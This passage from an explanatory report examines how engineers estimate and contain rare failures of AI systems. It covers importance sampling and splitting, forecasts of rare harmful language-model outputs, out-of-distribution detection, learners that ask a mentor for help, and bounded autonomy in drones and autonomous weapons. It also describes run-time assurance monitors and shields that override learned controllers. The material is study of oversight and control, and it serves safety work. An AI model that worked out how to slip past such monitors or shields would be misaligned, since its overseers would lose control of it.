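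Combining all this evidence justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, though Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement. They revisited the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and stood by their main conclusion. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment and its answer key were right.

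They also rejected a view others had attributed to them, that there is one fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

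### Making rare failures appear sooner

Most simulated trials of a good system are uneventful. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. If *P* is the real distribution of situations and *Q* the one engineers use in the simulator, the estimated failure rate is

$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$

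The bracketed term is 1 if the system fails in situation $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. The fraction gives less weight to situations that the simulator produces too often.

Suppose a drone crashes only if its sensor cuts out and a strong gust hits it on the same flight. Each happens independently on one flight in 1,000, so the crash rate is one in a million. Engineers simulate 1,000 flights in which each happens half the time. About 250 flights crash, and each crash is weighted by $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four in a million, to correct for making both events more common. The estimated crash rate is about one in a million, with a standard error of 5 or 6%. Ordinary simulation would need about 330 million flights for the same precision.

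The method works much worse when engineers do not know which conditions matter. Suppose they also raise the probability of 20 irrelevant events from one in 1,000 to 50%. Each change roughly doubles the average squared weight, so together they multiply it by about a million. The estimate is then less precise than one from ordinary simulation with the same number of flights. Liu and Feng point out that this is why most importance-sampling tests of self-driving cars cover only short scenes with few other road users.

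Splitting leaves the simulator's rules unchanged. Engineers start many runs, pause them at intervals, copy those that seem to be heading for the rare event and stop the rest. The copies share the original run's weight, so if a run is split in two, each copy counts as half a run. If the event is the last of six stages of danger and one run in ten reaches each new stage, the event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Engineers can estimate that chance with 1,000 runs per stage, or 6,000 in total.

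*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) used splitting to study extreme heatwaves in PlaSim, a fairly simple physical climate model. The researchers started 400 runs on 2 July and looked for extreme heat in the week starting 1 August. Every five simulated days, a fast learned model made 100 forecasts from each run, and the average forecast temperature for the target week was the run's score. In the later rounds, the program stopped low-scoring runs and copied high-scoring ones, with tiny changes so that the copies would diverge.

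The splitting results matched those of 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs, even for heatwaves expected once in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary runs were accurate only for heatwaves expected at least once every 50 years or so. For events expected once in 10,000 years, splitting was generally about 100 times as efficient as ordinary runs, although it improved precision only about tenfold for the rarest French heatwaves.

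The choice of score strongly affected the results. An older version of the method, which scored runs by their current temperature, found almost no events beyond the once-in-100-years level, falsely suggesting that heatwaves could not get any hotter. The learned model gave wrong probabilities when used alone, but it ranked runs well enough to guide the physical model.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for a system to fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) apply it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* to a prototype system for preventing collisions between aircraft. A reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise or the other pilot's manoeuvres. At each step it receives the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability as its reward, so unlikely disturbances are penalised more. If a run ends without a collision, the program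 receives a further penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. It therefore learns to cause collisions using disturbances that are as likely as possible.

Searching for situations in which a system fails gives engineers examples of failures to fix, but not a failure rate. A variant searches for situations in which one version of a system fails and another does not. This could help an army check whether a retrained target recogniser has new weaknesses.

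Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined reinforcement learning with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test when these were most informative. Because critical moments are rare, they cut the uneventful ones out of the training data and joined up the rest. They then reweighted the test results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing.

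### Rare outputs from language models

A language model may answer a few thousand test questions safely and then give a dangerous answer to one of the billions it receives in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, so researchers can calculate the chance that a question will produce a particular harmful answer, even if the model never gives that answer in testing. They calculate this chance for many questions and study how the highest probabilities rise as the number of questions grows.

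Jones and colleagues found that these top probabilities follow a regular pattern. If *p* is the probability for the riskiest question so far, −ln *p* shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each tenfold increase in questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance. Written as a power of ten, the probability has gone from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, so the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third. If that pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a 1 in 10,000 chance, and the riskiest of a million about 1 in 60. The forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the researchers had tested.

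Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. The outputs had probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The models were small enough to run more than 4 billion times, so the estimates could be checked against the true probabilities. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling, which searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, did best. Fitting a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolating into the tail did worse, but still beat ordinary sampling. Both methods would be harder to check on a large commercial model, because running it enough times to learn the true probabilities would be too expensive.

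### Errors in the assumed distribution

Every probability these methods produce depends on an assumption about how situations arise. In the drone example, engineers assumed that sensor failures and gusts were independent. If both come from the same storms and always occur together, the true crash rate is one in 1,000, a thousand times the estimate. Simulating more flights would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Lancelin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, which did not examine how well PlaSim represents real extreme heat.

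For language models, the assumption is about which questions people will ask. A forecast based on ordinary users' questions may be far too low if somebody is deliberately searching for a question that triggers the failure. A wartime enemy likewise searches for ways to make a target recogniser fail. If jamming cuts out the drone's sensor on every flight, the crash rate rises to one in 1,000 even if the engineers were right about the gusts.

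Stress testing is less affected by this, because a failure it finds is useful even if the simulator has its probability wrong. But like any test run in simulation, it cannot find a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out.

### Near misses

Real near misses avoid some of these problems because nobody has to simulate them, and they are much more common than disasters. According to California figures that Liu and Feng cite, self-driving cars being tested in 2021 handed control to a human, or had one take over, about once every 50,000 miles. At that rate, it takes 4.8 million miles of driving to record the 96 events needed to measure the rate to within 20%, compared with 8.8 billion miles for deaths.

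The hard part is estimating how many near misses would have become disasters, and Waymo's figures show how wrong such an estimate can be. Among the human drivers in its comparison, about one injury crash in 18 was serious or fatal. At that rate, Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious or fatal ones, but there were only about 3. The type of crash may partly explain the difference. In 48 of the 78 recent Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The human ratio gave too high an estimate here, but it could just as easily be too low for a different system.

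Records also leave out many near misses. In October 2025 a Waymo car drove onto a freeway by mistake and stopped in a traffic lane. Four vehicles got past safely. The next one hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match the way police data count vehicles, so this crash does not count. The four vehicles that got past would not appear in any crash statistics.

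For nuclear war, the near misses are false alarms and crises that ended peacefully. Investigators can study them to learn how equipment and people fail, and can fix those faults. But they cannot calculate what share of such incidents lead to a nuclear attack, because none has. Governments also keep many details secret, so outside researchers may never hear about some of the most informative cases.

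### Exercises

A military exercise stages the event that has not happened. Armies can use real crews, vehicles and jammers, which avoids many of the assumptions built into a simulator. But each large exercise provides only one trial, or a few. After ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 26%, and that limit applies only to wars that resemble the exercises.

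Exercises are better at finding failures than at measuring how rare they are. A single failure disproves a claim that a system always works under jamming. The officers playing the enemy should be free to look for weak points, even though this makes the exercise's failure rate a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

People may also behave differently when they know they are in an exercise. Unannounced tests would measure their normal performance better, but in nuclear warning such tests are dangerous because an officer might mistake a simulated attack for a real one and act on it. If these tests became common, officers might also dismiss a real attack as a test.

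## Can a system tell when to stop and ask?

Even a carefully tested system may meet situations that no test included. It can avoid some of the harm if it recognises these situations and abstains, meaning it declines to decide and passes the case to a person or a fallback such as a backup controller.

### When asking is worth the cost

The limit for acting alone follows the same reasoning as Seldin's fire alarm. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being wrong, an error costs $C_e$, a question costs $C_q$ and the person who answers is always right, acting is cheaper on average only when

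$p\,C_e < C_q \;\Rightarrow\; p < \frac{C_q}{C_e}$

If an error is 1,000 times as bad as having to ask a question, the model should act without asking only when its chance of error is below 0.1%. If the person who answers is sometimes wrong, the limit rises by that person's error rate.

The rule depends on the true chance of error, but a system has only the model's estimate. Suppose a model assigns 99.95% confidence to its answer on each of 10,000 images. If that confidence is accurate, acting on all of them leads to about 5 errors, which are as bad as asking 5,000 questions, or half as bad as asking about every image. If conditions have changed and the model is wrong on 2% of images, it makes 200 errors, which are as bad as asking 200,000 questions. The system still acts on every image without asking, because the model's confidence has not changed.

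A strict limit gives some protection against overconfidence. The Air Force recogniser that was 90% confident and 25% accurate put its chance of error at 10%, well above the 0.1% limit, so it would have asked about every image. If an error were only five times as bad as a question, the limit would be 20%, and the recogniser would have acted on every image and been wrong on three-quarters of them.

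### Confidence, disagreement and distance

A classifier gives each answer a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With the usual conversion, scores of 8 for "tank" and 1 for "truck" give 99.9% confidence in "tank". Scores of 1 and −6 give the same confidence, because only the difference between them matters. "Neither" gets no percentage. Low confidence identifies unfamiliar inputs only if they produce similar scores for every answer, and training does not ensure this.

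Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe how a model trained to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains features that distinguish the two animals. Familiar pictures can also produce low confidence, for instance when one shows several objects. The team tested 14 image models with the detection threshold set so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. Scores based on confidence still let through more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures on average. At those rates, a system that sees 9,900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar pictures would ask about 495 of the familiar ones and fewer than 40 of the unfamiliar ones.

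Engineers can instead train several models and have the system ask a person when the models disagree. This assumes that the models agree only where the training data was enough to determine the answer. D'Amour's 50 image classifiers differed on some kinds of altered pictures, but models that have all learned the same shortcut will make the same mistake. Adding training data can also make this kind of check less reliable. Li and colleagues used a method that, like a group of models, averages over many plausible settings of a model's internal numbers. As they added training data, the plausible settings converged and the method became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

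A third approach measures how far an input lies from the training data, usually by comparing the numbers the model computes internally. It assumes that those numbers reflect whatever makes the input unusual. Li and colleagues trained a model on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the distance measure could identify dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, because the training had not required the model to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

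Including an "anything else" class in training can help a system reject unfamiliar objects, but it may work only for those that resemble the examples in that class. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice. Similarly, a recogniser trained to reject captured decoys could fail to reject decoys of a new design.

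### Do detectors measure the right thing?

A generative model learns what the training data look like, without labels, and can be used to flag unlikely inputs as unfamiliar. However, a familiar input can also be unlikely. Suppose familiar measurements follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally unlikely. Yet if both kinds of measurement are equally common, −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as unfamiliar, while 2 is about seven times as likely to be unfamiliar. Calculating those odds requires knowing where the unfamiliar data lie. Li and colleagues conclude that generative models do not solve the problem in principle, and they found some that failed badly in practice.

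Generative models can still help. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) altered recordings of brain activity, for example by swapping electrodes or changing the sampling rate. Detectors built on a classifier mostly missed these changes, while those built on a generative model did considerably better and improved as the changes grew larger. But both kinds were useful for predicting when the classifier's diagnosis would be wrong, since many errors occur on familiar but difficult cases.

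Whether a system should ask depends on its risk of error, so a good detector of unfamiliar inputs may be a poor guide to when to ask. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at detecting errors. Bomatter and Gouk recommend combining the two signals, which seems right because each catches failures that the other misses.

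Choosing a detector by its published ranking is risky too, because the ranking can change with the images. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on 17 sets of images. Some detectors use the absolute strength of the best match, and others use how far it stands out from the alternatives. In the tank example, the first kind would distinguish a score of 8 from a score of 1, and the second would not. On photographs of birds, a detector of the first kind missed 2% of unfamiliar images and one of the second kind missed 23%, but the order reversed on a large general collection. Every detector missed at least 89% of unfamiliar images on its hardest set. Flagging an image when any of several signals looked unusual reduced one detector's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%.

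The tests themselves can be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that one benchmark had mislabeled a class from the training data as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised a score from 0.326, worse than guessing, to 0.911.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. In the most common version, engineers set aside *n* labelled cases and score how badly the model's output fits each correct answer, for instance as 1 minus the model's confidence in that answer. To be wrong at most a share α of the time, they sort the scores and take the one at position

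$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$

as a limit. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores no worse than the limit. The system can then act if the set holds one answer and ask if it holds more.

With 999 cases and α = 0.1%, the limit is the worst of the 999 scores. If the new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is worse than all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any model, even a bad one. With fewer than 999 cases, the set would have to include every possible answer to give the same guarantee.

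This guarantee is an average over all cases, so it doesn't quite meet the cost rule. If one image in 1,000 shows snow, the set could be wrong on every snow image and still be right 99.9% of the time. If the system acts on only a tenth of cases, all the errors could fall among them, making its error rate 1% when it acts.

Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because a new case is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows how to restore it when only the mix of inputs has changed, by giving more weight to old cases that resemble those in the new setting. Engineers must know how much more or less common each kind of input has become, or estimate this from many unlabelled inputs from the new setting. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar correction for label shift. Engineers can't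 make either correction before a war starts, because they have no data from it, and neither correction covers concept shift.

When the kind of shift is unknown, some methods adjust the limit as results come in. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), they guarantee coverage only on average over the stream of cases. A daily warning system could meet a 99.9% guarantee over 1,000 days and still be wrong on the one day an attack occurs.

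### Can any algorithm learn to detect the unfamiliar?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector as the data grow. Let α now be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use, $R_{in}(h)$ the error rate of a detector *h* on familiar inputs and $R_{out}(h)$ its error rate on unfamiliar ones. Learning is possible only if

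$\min_h\left[(1-\alpha)R_{in}(h) + \alpha R_{out}(h)\right] = (1-\alpha)\min_h R_{in}(h) + \alpha \min_h R_{out}(h)$

for every α. In other words, one detector must be able to do as well on both kinds of input as separate specialists would.

A detector cannot reliably separate two kinds of cases when they overlap in the data, as when minelayers leave the same radar tracks as fishing boats. If it accepts those tracks, it misses minelayers, and if it flags them, it raises false alarms on fishing boats. The better choice depends on how common minelayers are, which can't be learned from records of fishing boats.

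Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, because a limited sample may not show where familiar inputs end. Learning is still possible in some cases, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. The team concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they drop the requirement that one amount of data be enough for every case, and several of the negative results become positive. However, a commander would still not know whether the data collected so far were enough.

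### Learning when mistakes are permanent

The cost rule treats each decision separately, but small risks add up. A system that acts 1,000 times with a 0.1% chance of disaster each time has only a 37% chance of avoiding disaster throughout. Plaut and colleagues therefore made the learner's objective the product

$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$

where $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the learner takes action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$, and *T* is the number of decisions. The learner can ask a mentor what to do, but never observes these chances. The result rests on four main assumptions:

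- the mentor has a fixed way of acting, which need not be perfect;
- an action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one;
- the learner knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn from if mistakes were harmless;
- the learner can measure how far a situation is from earlier ones.

At each step, the algorithm picks an action using the policies that have agreed best with the mentor so far. It then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action. If none is similar enough, it asks the mentor what to do. It also occasionally asks at random to keep improving. It can therefore take a wrong action only in a situation similar to one where the mentor chose that action, which limits the added danger. As *T* grows, the algorithm's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share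 of decisions on which it asks falls towards zero.

The guarantee fails without the third assumption. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one region doesn't help in another. A learner that rarely asks for help must guess in most regions, and the small risks add up until catastrophe is almost certain.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to a learner that must achieve something as well as stay safe. The questions become rarer very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of decisions that need a question shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constants, after a million decisions the bound is 3% for one number, 53% for ten, and 81% for the 31 numbers that the racing drone Swift received.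 The team expects that starting with existing data could improve this a great deal, and acknowledges that measuring similarity perfectly amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor. Its learner follows a given policy unless a situation looks too unfamiliar, in which case it does nothing. This assumes that inaction is safe, which is reasonable for a drone looking for targets but not for a ship under missile attack.

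### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that decides when to ask for help without measuring similarity. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each from experience. It takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of the total probability, say 95%, and chooses the plan with the best worst case among them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor might do much better, or when every plan could end in total loss.

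This agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and it defers less and less often. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers never thought of. This is because the list includes a model identical to the real world except that all reward stops once the event happens. As long as the agent considers that model, no plan that causes the event looks worthwhile.

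The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the weight the agent gave that model at the start. If *w* is one in a billion, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be within one hundred-billionth of 1. Letting the mentor make the decisions for a long time first could raise *w*. But the true world must be on the list, and a list long enough to make that likely is far too long to compute with. Plaut's algorithm needs stronger assumptions about similarity, but Plaut proves how fast questions become rarer, while Cohen and Hutter prove only that questions eventually become rarer.

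### Asking for help in a war

Both theories need a mentor who performs well enough to copy. A trained analyst may be good enough for identifying vehicles, at least until the enemy changes its camouflage. In nuclear warning, the learner would only approach the performance of a person who has never faced a real attack. The assumption of a fixed mentor also fits war poorly. If the right response to a loitering boat changes overnight, the boat still looks familiar, so nothing triggers the algorithm to ask for help.

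Whether a system should ask also depends on how soon someone can answer. If a ship will be hit before anyone can reply, asking is as harmful as an error, and the system should act on its best guess however unsure it is. Questions also tend to arrive together. If 100 drones meet a new decoy at once and one operator needs 30 seconds for each question, the last drone waits 50 minutes for an answer. An enemy that learns this can use cheap, strange-looking objects to keep the operator busy.

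Jamming is most likely where drones most need help. If the enemy jams the areas where it has placed its decoys, every drone that needs to ask for help may be unable to. Engineers must therefore decide in advance what a system does when nobody answers. Returning to base may be safe for an attack drone, but an air-defence system that holds fire lets the missile through.

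## How can built-in limits keep a failure small?

Engineers can limit in advance how much damage a system can do, even if it doesn't detect its own failure or gets no response when it requests help. Bounded autonomy means letting a system act on its own only within limits of time, place, target, force or authority, and enforcing those limits with something other than the model. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre describes autonomy as the freedom to perform some task, in some environment, for some period of time, and gives the thermostat as a very bounded example. A faulty thermostat can do little harm beyond leaving a house cold.

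The worst a system can do is often much easier to predict than the ways it might fail. Nobody can list every picture that would fool a drone's target recogniser. But a drone with one warhead and 20 minutes of battery will hit at most one target, within 20 minutes' flight of where it took off.

### Harm before correction

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls the harm a system could do before anyone corrects it its damage potential. It depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach, and how long people take to stop it. A simplified version for a whole fleet is

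$H = r \times t \times n$

where *r* is the harm one faulty copy does per unit of time, *t* is the time until someone stops it, and *n* is the number of copies that share the fault.

Suppose a drone mistakes buses for armoured carriers and can attack one target every ten minutes, and its operators need an hour to notice and stop it. It would hit six buses if it had plenty of ammunition, but only one if it carried a single munition, however slow the operators were. A fleet of 500 drones with the same fault would hit 3,000 buses in the first case and 500 in the second. Stopping the fleet after 20 minutes would cut the 3,000 to 1,000, but the single-shot drones would all have struck already, so only launching fewer of them at once would have reduced the 500.

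When many copies fail together because they share a fault, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Suppose each of the 500 drones has a 1% chance of failing on a mission. If the failures are independent, about five drones will fail, and the chance of more than 20 failing is less than one in a million. If all the drones run the same software and the 1% is the chance of meeting a situation the software can't handle, usually none will fail, but about once in 100 missions all 500 will. The average is five failures per mission in both cases, so the average failure rate doesn't distinguish between them.

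Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. People are less prone to failing together, Scharre argues, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. That seems right for errors of perception, though a wrong order or an outdated map can mislead a whole army. Using several different models across a fleet would reduce *n*, though the models would still share some failures.

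Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. All four could use the same sensor and recognition software, and so make the same mistakes.

| Weapon | Time it can search | Wrong targets it could hit | What operators can do after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | One | Fire no more |
| Harpy, which circles until it finds a radar and dives into it | More than 2.5 hours | One | Launch no more, though they may be unable to recall those in the air |
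| Drone that asks before each strike (hypothetical) | Hours | One per approval | Refuse the next request |
| Drone that strikes without asking (hypothetical) | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Possibly nothing until it returns |

The measure leaves out escalation. If a drone on patrol during a crisis sinks one ship, the direct harm is limited to that ship, but the attack could start a war. Scharre warns that sending out such a drone might mean delegating the decision to start hostilities. Limiting the drone's ammunition doesn't address this risk, so in a crisis the limit has to be on its authority to fire at all.

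### Kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | What has to work | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The warhead disarms after 20 minutes | A clock or a battery | The harm comes early |
| Area | The drone may not cross a set boundary | Navigation | Jamming, false satellite signals, or civilians inside the boundary |
| Target type | The weapon attacks only radars that are transmitting | The sensor that identifies targets | The sensor makes the very error the limit should contain |
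| Number of engagements | One missile per flight | A counter, or an empty rack | The army launches many copies at once |
| Reversible actions only | The system may track a target but not fire | A correct judgement of what people can undo | An action that looks harmless has lasting effects |
| Staged release | Ten drones on the first day, 50 on the second | Somebody who checks the results in between | The fault appears only later, or only in large numbers |

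Limits on time and ammunition are the most dependable because they can be enforced physically. A drone can't fire a missile it isn't carrying, whatever its software does. Limits on target type are the weakest if the same recogniser both chooses the target and checks that it is allowed. A separate, simpler sensor would help, such as one that detects whether a radar is transmitting.

Limits on target type can also be hard to define. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, even if they stay inside the area the commander chose.

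A landmine with no time limit can kill a farmer decades after the war. In the 2020 interview, Scharre points out that armies could use mines lawfully if they marked and recorded the minefields, but many scattered them from the air instead. A limit that depends on busy soldiers following a procedure is much weaker than one built into the weapon. A 1996 UN protocol therefore requires built-in limits on anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

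Releasing an update in stages limits how many machines a shared fault can affect at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at the same time. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Here *t* was fairly short, but *n* was enormous. Sending the update to a few thousand machines first would probably have revealed the fault, and CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages.

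### What governments require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires enough testing and training to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a period and an area consistent with its commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Scharre (2023) notes that the 2012 version limited only time, and that the 2023 version added area and left room for other limits. The 2023 version also softened the standard to sufficient confidence, whereas the 2012 version asked the Pentagon to "ensure" that weapons would stay within the limit.

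The directive sets no figures for time or area, so a commander who intends a ten-hour search of 1,000 square kilometres is within the rules if the weapon stays within those bounds. It also doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, as War on the Rocks points out. Senior officials must approve some weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense. A law summarised in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't judge how tight the limits are in practice.

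The wording may also be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In a letter to the defence secretary that month, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of risks to American and allied forces from a rapid revision, and asked what would offset them if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending in late July.

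Governments agree more about which kinds of limit to use than about whether to make them binding. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limiting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. In 2023 a UN group of government experts, which works by consensus, agreed that states should limit the same four things when necessary.

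The 128 states in the UN convention on certain conventional weapons held a review conference in November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on these weapons, although the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting or open to one. Experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding, so each army will mostly set its own limits for at least the next two years.

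### Run-time assurance

Some limits require a system to act rather than just stop. An aircraft that is about to hit a mountain can't switch itself off. Run-time assurance handles such cases by putting a simple, checked monitor alongside a complex controller:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft.
2. Many times a second, the monitor measures the aircraft's position and motion and predicts what would happen if the backup took over.
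3. If waiting any longer would leave the backup too little room to keep the aircraft safe, the monitor hands over control.
4. The backup carries out a simple manoeuvre that engineers have tested or proved in advance. It returns control once the danger has passed.

Consider a drone that must not cross a boundary. If it flies towards the boundary at speed *v*, brakes at rate *a* and takes a time τ to react, the monitor must hand over when the remaining distance *d* falls to

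$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, travels 10 metres before braking and 40 while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. At twice the speed it needs 180 metres. Engineers need to check only the monitor, the handover and the brakes, not why the neural network headed for the boundary, and this is a far smaller job than checking the network. But if a tailwind halves the braking, the drone needs 90 metres at the lower speed and will overshoot a 50-metre allowance by 40, so engineers must add a margin for the worst conditions they expect.

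The best-known working example is the automatic ground-collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began using on F-16s in 2014. It protects against human error, but the same design would work with a learned controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to avoid the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive that followed.

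Collisions with the ground previously caused about three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These saves are unusually good evidence for a safety limit, because recorded flight data show how close each aircraft came to crashing. But a count of saves doesn't show how often the system acted needlessly or too late. The system's designers ranked doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way above avoiding collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

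The problem also suits the method very well because the ground is mapped and does not move, engineers know how an F-16 climbs, and climbing is nearly always safe. The system does not protect against other aircraft, which move and are not on any map.

### Shielding a system while it learns

Reinforcement learning normally discovers bad actions by trying them. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed putting a shield between the learner and the world to block any action that could lead to a forbidden state. Engineers write the rule and a simplified model of how the world can respond to each action. A program then works backwards to find the states from which the learner can always keep to the rule. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that do not break the rule, and repeatedly removes any state where every available action might lead outside the set:

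$W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k\}$

When there is nothing left to remove, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the learner inside the remaining set.

Suppose a program controls the tap on a 100-litre tank that must never overflow. The tap adds up to 2 litres a second, and once open it can't close for three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres wouldn't make the tank overflow immediately, but up to 6 litres could flow in before the tap can close, 1 litre more than the tank has room for. The shield therefore blocks the program from opening the tap when the tank holds more than 94 litres. The tank never overflows, even early in training when the program's choices are almost random.

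This guarantee holds only if the simplified model covers everything the real tank can do. If the model omits a second pipe that leaks into the tank, the tank can still overflow. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of measurements. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each give $10^{20}$ states, too many to check one by one. Engineers must also write the rule in terms of things the system can measure, such as a water level. They can't do that for "do not attack civilians", because no instrument measures whether someone is a civilian. Finally, a learner may come to rely on its shield and behave dangerously if someone removes it.

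### Trading halts and order limits

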